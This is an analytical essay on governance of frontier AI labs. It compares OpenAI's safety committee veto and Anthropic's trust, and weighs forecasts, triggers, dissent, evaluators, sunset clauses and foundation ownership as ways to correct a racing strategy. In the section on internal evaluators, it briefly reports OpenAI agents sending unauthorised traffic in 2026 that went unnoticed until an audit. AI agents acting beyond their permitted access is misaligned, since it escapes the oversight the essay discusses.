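If management wanted to abandon OpenAI's promise to pause at "critical" risk and release a model that had reached that level, an internal group would assess the risks and recommend safeguards. Altman or someone he designated would make the final decision on whether the model was safe enough.

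The safety committee could then stop the release. Not For Private Gain (2026) considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, but it describes this power as effectively a right of approval and welcomes the nonprofit's keeping it. The committee also oversees safety during development, so it could presumably object before the model was finished. If the committee stopped a release, Altman couldn't overrule it. He would have to persuade the foundation's board to change the committee or its powers, and the attorneys general would expect advance notice of any loss of power.

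But the attorneys general can't make the committee say no; they only protect its right to do so. If its members approved a reckless release after an orderly discussion, a court would have little to enforce. The attorneys general might also agree to looser terms. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard and co-author of the paper on Ben & Jerry's, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI could ask them to modify the 2025 agreement if the company's structure made it harder to list at a good price.

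Anthropic's trust can change who runs the company but has no power over a particular model. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a particular model, but it can't replace the company's leaders. If the committee kept blocking releases, it would slow OpenAI down, but the company would still be training the next model with the same aim.

### Will the guardians do too little or too much?

Most legal scholars who have studied these structures expect the people in charge of the mission to give way to profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes that this drift may be inevitable because large technology partners and staff with shares will push for it. Fried and Reiter quote a paper by Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir, which finds that directors appointed to serve the public usually lack financial leverage, so their influence is "largely symbolic".

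Anthropic's listing partly tests this theory. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, according to Zinner, but hold shares without ordinary votes. Several suppliers of chips and computing power also bought non-voting shares when Anthropic listed. They still have influence through their contracts, which determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. But Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the share sales and owes about $71 billion under its contracts over the following year. For now it can risk disappointing a supplier, which OpenAI could not do in 2023.

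Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite failure. They call the trustees and foundation directors "guardians", meaning people who can override investors but answer to nobody. Since nobody can pay guardians according to how much good they do for humanity, nothing corrects them when they are wrong. Guardians may then harm both investors and their own cause.

The paper's main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that they would not renew the licence of the company selling the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

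Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's firing of Altman as a second such failure, because the directors lost their seats and safety-minded researchers later left. They conclude that a kill switch like Anthropic's reduces the danger, but admit that it also makes guardians more timid.

Two cases are weak evidence for a rule, and the OpenAI case fits it poorly because the directors never ordered the company to slow down. Ben & Jerry's directors also got along with Unilever for two decades before they quarreled. (Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes in the paper.) Still, the paper is right that taking away a guardian's financial interest doesn't supply a reason to decide well, though it removes one reason to decide badly.

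Fried and Reiter also doubt that guardians at one or two companies can do much for society, because companies without guardians will take whatever opportunities the others give up. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic started from the same premise, and a trustee who accepts it has little reason ever to hold Anthropic back.

### What insulation protects

Defenders of these structures accept that they weaken investors, and see that as the purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that the company expects to make decisions whose consequences "reach far beyond Anthropic", and that trustees without a financial interest can weigh the public's interests alongside the shareholders'. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* makes a similar claim for the company's foundation, calling the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry".

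The training delay that Amodei announced eleven days after the shares began trading supports the defenders. Nobody at Anthropic could have won a campaign against him over it, whereas an unhappy investor at an ordinary company could have bought a large stake, proposed new directors and campaigned against the chief executive with some chance of winning.

If the evidence turned against the race to the top in 2028, a pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies might have good reason to want Anthropic to stop competing, since it would lose more from a disaster in the wider economy than it would gain from one company's profits. But the fund would have no more power over Amodei than a speculator who wanted the models released sooner, because the founders' votes block both.

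The trust keeps investors from controlling the board, but its members didn't found the company and could in principle decide that the founders were wrong. The founders' special share protects their judgment, whether good or bad. A company worried only about greedy investors could have given the trust all seven board seats and the founders no extra votes. Anthropic's founders would reply that they understand the technology and its dangers better than outsiders do, and that trustees who could be persuaded to abandon safety would be dangerous too.

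It therefore matters whether the trustees could recognise a mistaken strategy. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Its members know about public health, central banking, national security and physics. That experience would help them notice a chief executive who was hiding something, but they would find it harder to judge the claim that Anthropic makes its rivals more careful. They would need evidence about what other labs do and why, but much of what they hear about Anthropic's influence will probably come from Anthropic.

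Three trustees who came to doubt the founding thesis could legally install a board that shared their doubts. They would still have to challenge a plan that investors have just paid for, and find people willing to run the company on a different one. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making AI that improves AI the core of the business, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it. Directors can change such a plan after a listing, but shareholders who bought because of it would object, and so would many of the staff.

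## Which arrangements help a company correct its strategy?

Intel once abandoned the product that its investors had funded and its staff had joined to make, the kind of change that Anthropic's trustees would find so hard. Gordon Moore and Robert Noyce started the company in 1968 to make memory chips, and for a few years it had almost the whole market. By the mid-1980s Japanese companies were making better memory chips for less money. Intel's share of the market for DRAM, the main kind, had fallen to 2% or 3%, according to Stanford GSB (1996). Intel left the DRAM business, concentrated on microprocessors, and by 1992 was the largest chip maker in the world.

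In mid-1985, Andrew Grove, then Intel's president, asked Moore, the chief executive, what their successor would do if the board threw them both out. "He would get us out of memories," Moore said, and Grove asked why they shouldn't do it themselves. Grove later described the decision to leave the memory business in a book that Commoncog's *Intel's Near Death Moment* quotes.

Much of the exit had already happened by then. Robert Burgelman, a Stanford professor who studied the episode, concluded that middle managers had in effect left DRAM in 1983 and 1984 (summarised in Lécuyer 2019, *Confronting the Japanese Challenge*). Their rule was to give factory capacity to whichever product earned the highest margin per wafer, the disc of silicon that a factory cuts into chips. If, for example, a wafer of memory chips earned $500 and a wafer of microprocessors $2,000, a production planner would give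 the next free wafer to microprocessors without needing an opinion about Intel's future.

*How visible is the visible hand of top management in strategic renewals?* (Mollona, 2017) treats the rule as a guard against escalation of commitment, but the rule did not control all of Intel's spending. According to Innosight, memory brought in only 4% of sales when Grove and Moore talked but still took a third of the research budget.

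Grove then spent months arguing with managers who held two beliefs "as strong as religious dogmas": that Intel needed memory chips to refine its technology, and that customers wanted a full range of products. He moved the head of the memory business to another job, but even the replacement persuaded him to finish developing a chip they both knew Intel would not sell. When Intel told its customers it was leaving the memory business, most had already found other suppliers, and some remarked that the decision had taken a long time. Intel could have tested the belief about customers years earlier with a few phone calls.

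Lécuyer writes that Intel's leaders understood the Japanese lead later than most of their American peers, and that the company's recovery depended on thoroughly reforming its factories as well as leaving the memory business. The experience did not make Intel permanently adaptable. Grove, who ran the company from 1987 to 1998, focused so narrowly on personal computers that its attempts to enter other businesses suffered.

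### What the labs lack

Intel's mistake cost it money, but a lab's revenue may keep growing even if its racing makes the world less safe. A rule that gave the lab's computing power to the most profitable use would make it race harder. Burgelman and Grove advised companies to put the burden of proof on managers who want to forgo immediate profits for "strategic reasons", as Stanford GSB reports. This counted against the managers who defended memory chips at Intel, but at a lab it would count against anyone who wanted to delay a model.

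Intel also had another business ready, because a small team had worked on microprocessors since 1970. An AI lab's safety researchers could use more chips and colleagues, but their work brings in little revenue.

A lab might still copy Intel's rule using a different measure. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest watching for "review debt", which builds up when a lab trains a new model before it has dealt with the problems it found in the last one. A lab could move a fixed share of its chips from training to testing for every serious problem left unresolved for more than a month. Like Intel's planners, the people applying the rule would not need to agree about strategy.

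### Forecasts and triggers written in advance

Some evidence from medicine suggests that people reach different conclusions when they write down beforehand how they will judge a result. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a benefit on their main measure. Researchers running the later trials had to register that measure in advance, and only 2 of 25 (8%) reported a benefit. Other changes in the trials may have contributed to the drop, but researchers who can choose the measure afterwards can usually find one that makes the treatment look good.

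Managers can also explain away evidence about rivals if they don't record their predictions first. Suppose a lab's managers are 80% sure that rivals would race whatever the lab did. Before a planned delay, they write down that a rival has a 10% chance of delaying too if that belief is true, and a 60% chance if it is false. A rival then delays. By Bayes' rule, their confidence should fall to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.12), or 40%. Managers who had written nothing down might decide afterwards that even a rival determined to race had a 50% chance of delaying for technical reasons. They would then still be 77% sure, and would feel that they had taken the evidence into account.

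A written trigger goes further by committing the company to act. The labs' safety frameworks are supposed to contain such triggers: if a model reaches a given level of danger, the company must have safeguards of a given strength or pause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

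In SaferAI's scoring, every company got below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" about steps like pausing, and did not make clear who had the final say. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which meant they could all lower their standards together. The scores cover only what the companies wrote, and some have since rewritten their frameworks. The standard is also demanding, and SaferAI helped develop it.

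Even a perfect score would not show that a company can correct a mistaken strategy, because these triggers concern dangerous models. A trigger for the race to the top might require the board to commission and publish the best case for leaving the frontier if no rival has copied any of three named practices by the end of 2028. Managers could still argue about what counts as copying. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that rules only move discretion to the people who define and measure the trigger.

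### Assigned and real dissent

For about four centuries the Catholic Church employed a devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that after the Church abolished the office in 1983, Pope John Paul II canonised more saints than the popes of the previous five centuries combined. This is weaker evidence of the office's effect than it seems, since a pope who wanted more saints had good reason to change the procedure.

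The evidence from experiments is clearer. In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups of business students work on a company's strategy. Groups that used a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, but their members were less satisfied and less keen to work together again. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed, and found that the real dissenters led their groups to more original thinking. In one of these studies, hearing a devil's advocate prompted people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

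In the most relevant experiment, reported by Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey in 2002, about 200 employees and managers discussed an investment in small groups and could then ask for further articles about it. Groups whose members had agreed from the start mostly asked for articles that supported their choice. A devil's advocate reduced this bias somewhat, and real disagreement reduced it more.

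These groups met briefly and had little at stake, so the results may not carry over to a board that has argued about AI for years. Still, they suggest that a lab would gain more by listening to people who believe racing is a mistake than by telling a loyal employee to argue against it. Because these people tend to leave, a lab may have to pay some of them to come back and write the case against its strategy.

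### Staff voice and whistleblower protection

Skilled staff have more influence at a frontier lab than at most companies. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, repeats an expert's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world once knew how to build a leading model. It proposes that staff use this influence to demand a seat on the board or a works council (an elected body that advises managers). It acknowledges that no single employee can stop a release and that leaders control the budget.

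Germany has tried worker directors on a large scale. In 1994 it stopped requiring newly formed stock corporations to give workers a third of their supervisory board seats, but older ones still had to. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded just before and just after the change. Worker directors made no difference to wages and, if anything, their companies invested more. At a frontier lab, more investment means more chips, so this result is less reassuring there than in most industries. Staff whose shares rise with the company's value may want to race as much as the founders do.

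Employees are good at detecting wrongdoing and often suffer for it. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the main financial regulator. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

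California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. But the law probably wouldn't protect an employee who reported evidence that Anthropic's example no longer influenced its rivals, because a mistaken strategy isn't a breach of the law.

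### Evaluators who work inside the lab

An outside evaluator with an employee's access can find problems that managers have missed or would rather not publish. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. A separate team might have understood it sooner because it would not have been busy with the next model.

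Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent for his evaluators, also have independent funding, a known sequence of warnings and orders, and the power to freeze a product or block a dividend. Evaluators without these can inspect, ask questions and publish findings, but they can't stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying evaluators from a fund that all the labs contribute to, so that no lab pays its own inspectors.

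An experiment in Gujarat, India, supports this idea. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. However, the auditors were measuring smoke against a legal limit, and most of what AI evaluators examine has no such limit.

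Supervisors may not use the powers they have. The Swiss financial supervisor had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, but never took the most drastic step before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

A team of evaluators that worked inside several labs could help with strategy, though nobody seems to have planned for this. The team could see whether one lab's safety practices spread to the others and how each lab reacted to another's releases. Anthropic's trustees would then depend less on Anthropic for evidence about the race to the top. The labs would have to agree to let the evaluators report such findings without revealing secrets, which may be hard for competitors.

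### A named person with a tested stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of someone who would lose something by failing to act to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it. They ask every lab to say publicly who can do this. An adequate answer names a person, gives the date the arrangement began and a number outsiders can check, and describes a procedure for stopping the system that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A lab that has never tested its procedure should say so.

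In a simple test, the named person could order a large training run to halt without warning the training team, while an outsider times how long the halt takes and records who tries to overrule the order. The paper also recommends counting decisions that changed after a challenge instead of counting stops, since many stops may only mean that earlier checks were weak. Those who object need the same protection as Toyota's assembly workers, any of whom can halt the production line without punishment.

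A lab could publish most of this alone, without slowing down, which makes it the easiest proposal here to adopt. The evidence for it is thin, consisting of fifty older practices, from football referees to quarantine, that the paper selected because they fit. Three of the paper's four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions. Incentives are another problem, because somebody who will take the blame for a disaster but not for a delay may block too much, and managers will then look for ways around them, while somebody who owes the job to the founder may never block anything.

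Like the veto of OpenAI's safety committee, such a stop would also leave the lab's leaders and strategy in place.

### Votes with an expiry date

A sunset clause ends founders' extra votes on a set date or after a set event. The argument for it is that a founder's special insight fades with time, while being unable to remove the founder becomes more harmful. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed that dual-class shares should expire after a period such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders with no tie to the founder vote to keep them.

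The best evidence comes from *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022), which compared American companies with dual-class shares to similar companies without them between 1980 and 2019. At the end of the year in which they listed, dual-class companies were worth 14% more relative to their assets. This premium then shrank and became a discount after about seven to nine years. The premium was largest at companies with young founders in management, and value fell most where the gap between insiders' votes and their share of the equity had widened.

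Only about 20% of the dual-class companies voluntarily gave all their shares equal votes within ten years of listing, and they became less likely to do so as they aged. Cremers and colleagues therefore lean towards a shareholder vote in the seventh year on whether to keep the unequal voting rights. They also warn that investors may accept founder-friendly terms from companies that are in fashion when they list. The valuation premium would then fade as those companies went out of fashion, whatever their shares' voting rights. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firms* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018), an earlier version of the study, found that companies that listed at a discount kept it, so the pattern of a fading premium doesn't hold for every company.

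Columbia law professor Zohar Goshen argues in *Against Mandatory Sunset for Dual Class Firms* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) that companies shouldn't be forced to end dual-class share structures after a set period, because vision doesn't run out on schedule. Apple launched the iPhone long after it listed, and its value grew more under Tim Cook, who was not a founder, than under Steve Jobs. He adds that the best 4% of listed companies account for the whole net gain of the American stock market since 1926, so a rule that ruined a few of them could cost more than it saved. He compares founder control to a motorcycle, which is less safe than a truck but better for some journeys.

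The motorcycle comparison works for investors, who choose to take the risk, but less well for a company whose founders think its product could kill people who never invested in it.

Timing is a more practical problem for frontier labs. A seven-year sunset at Anthropic would take effect in November 2033, long after Amodei expects the most important decisions to be made. Shareholders who gained power on that date might also want the company to go faster. Boards can also postpone a sunset, as *Extending dual-class stock* (Berger, Fisch and Solomon, 2024) discusses. A Delaware court accepted one such extension at The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company.

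### Foundations as owners

Foundations own controlling stakes in several of Denmark's largest companies, including Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. A foundation can't sell out to a bidder as scattered shareholders can, and it usually has both a charitable purpose and a duty to look after the company. Steen Thomsen and colleagues have found that such companies survive longer than others, borrow less and replace their managers less often. Thomsen and Caspar Rose found in 2004 that those listed in Copenhagen performed no worse than other listed companies. This is good evidence that foundations prevent drift, but low turnover of managers could reflect either patience or lock-in.

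How close a foundation is to its company seems to matter. Henry Hansmann and Thomsen studied more than a hundred foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and measured the "managerial distance" between each company and its foundation, which is greater when, for example, their boards share few members. Companies at a greater distance were more profitable. This result counts against the overlapping boards at OpenAI, although better companies may have chosen to keep more distance from their foundations.

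Novo Nordisk shows that a foundation can force a change. In 2025 the company was losing the market for weight-loss drugs to Eli Lilly, and it replaced its chief executive. The foundation, which holds about three-quarters of the votes, then wanted to replace more of the board than the chair would accept. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chair took over as chair of the company. Unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, the foundation had a plan for who would take charge. But like Intel, it acted because sales and the share price had disappointed. Danish foundations have rarely had reason to make a profitable company give up profits.

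### Can founders plan for their own mistakes?

*Imprinting by Design* (Bryant, 2014) argues that founders can make a young company more adaptable by choosing which memories it keeps. Founding teams share stories about their past, and these stories enter the company through routines, symbols and archives. Hewlett-Packard, for example, preserves the garage where its founders started. Bryant suggests that founders record failures as well as successes, explain decisions by reference to the company's story, and reward staff who explore.

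This theory has no data behind it, and Intel's history gives it mixed support. Arguments in Intel's first years led to a custom of fierce but friendly debate, which Grove called "constructive confrontation". But he found open-minded discussion about memory chips "simply impossible". A company's general habit of debate may not extend to the belief it was built on.

Bryant also has risk-taking entrepreneurs in mind, and a lab that celebrated boldness might adapt mostly by racing harder. A lab's founders could use the same methods to preserve the memory of the conditions their original argument depended on. They could write down what they expected rivals to do and what would have persuaded them not to start the company, and have every new manager read it. Anthropic's description of a world in which AI safety is practically impossible could serve this purpose if staff regularly discussed whether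 they were living in it.

### The case for rigidity

Most of these arrangements make change easier, but a promise that is easy to drop does little to bind the company that made it. In the two-lab game, a lab paces only if it is confident enough that its rival will too, and a promise the rival can revise next month gives it little confidence. Such promises are also little assurance to people who join a lab because of them, as some probably joined Anthropic before it dropped its pause commitment.

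Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that a lab's managers will want to drop a promise. If they can drop it alone, the promise has a 17% chance of lasting five years. If an outside body must also agree, and agrees half the time, the chance rises to 44%.

A lab could set different rules for changing its safety commitments and its strategy. It could tighten a safety commitment at once, but loosen one only after a year's public notice and with an outside body's consent. It would review its forecasts and strategy every six months and publish a record of which forecasts had failed. The delay in loosening commitments would protect them when competition was fiercest and managers most wanted to drop them. It might also make it easier for managers to admit that a forecast was wrong, because no one would suspect them of seeking an excuse to abandon a safety commitment.

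The line between the two is not always clear. A promise to test every model above a certain size assumes that smaller models will be harmless, and if they aren't, the promise offers no protection against them. Founders could also present "we will stay at the frontier" as a safety commitment, which would make their strategy the hardest thing to change.

Companies may write vaguer commitments if they expect to be held to them. As Stelling and colleagues note, California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic pays SpaceX roughly that much for 35 minutes of computing power, so the fine is not much of a threat. A rule that a company could not undo for a year would be a serious threat, and the company's lawyers would probably ask for vaguer wording, such as "may consider".

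A year's notice may also be too long in a field that changes as quickly as AI. A lab that had promised to keep its best model from outsiders might need to share it quickly with hospitals whose software was under attack. The outside body could be allowed to shorten the notice if it published its reasons. If only one lab binds itself, careless rivals may overtake it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that binding stops take effect only once a set number of labs have signed, as some treaties do. That makes signing safer, but enough labs may never sign.

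Scheduled reviews can fail in less obvious ways. Burgelman describes two traps: in one, nobody debates, and in the other, people keep arguing and nothing happens. A review could avoid the second trap if the strategy expired on a set date, after which no new training run could begin until the board had voted to renew the strategy and published its reasons. The board might renew it every time, but others could later check those reasons.

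Despite these difficulties, the proposal seems worth trying for a few commitments that outsiders can verify and that are unlikely to become harmful, such as access for evaluators and advance notice of changes. It is much less suited to detailed technical thresholds.

### A false premise in four steps

A hypothetical lab races because its founders believe that rivals would race regardless. A fire at a data centre delays its next training run by four months. Within weeks, its two closest rivals postpone their own runs, and one tells investors that it can wait now that the leader has been delayed. The table gives a rough judgement of where each arrangement would help.

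| Arrangement | Detect | Challenge | Stop | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written forecasts | A lot | Some | – | – |
| Written triggers | Some | Some | A lot, if they cover strategy | – |
| Real dissent | Some | A lot | – | – |
| Assigned dissent | – | Some | – | – |
| Staff voice and protection | Some | A lot | Some | – |
| Outside evaluators | A lot | Some | Only with added powers | – |
| Named person with a stop | – | Some | A lot | – |
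| Foundation or trust | – | Some | Some | A lot |
| Sunset clause | – | – | – | Some, on its date |

Somebody has to notice that the rivals' delays are evidence about the founding thesis and not just good luck. A written forecast that gave such delays a 10% chance would make this hard to overlook. Without one, managers might assume that the rivals had technical trouble. Evaluators who worked inside all three labs could tell them whether that was true.

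An employee then challenges the strategy in a memo. The founders may have a good answer, such as that the rivals would not have waited longer than four months, or that a developer in another country never slowed down. A real dissenter is more likely than an assigned one to make them look for evidence, and a scheduled review would require the board to reply in writing. The lab could also test the point by delaying again, this time on purpose.

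By this time the data centre is working and the next training run is ready to start. Most powers to stop a run would be useless, because nothing is wrong with the model. The named person could hold the run only if the lab had agreed beforehand that an unanswered challenge to its strategy was a reason to stop. Staff could refuse to work on the run, but would probably do so only if many of them already agreed with the memo.

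Reversing the strategy is the hardest step, and few of these arrangements help with it. A founder who accepted the evidence could do it fastest, as Grove and Moore did. Otherwise, a trust or foundation would have to find new leaders willing to give up the lead and able to keep enough of the staff. The company would still owe years of payments for chips, and if it rented out the chips it no longer needed, the most likely customers would be the labs still racing.
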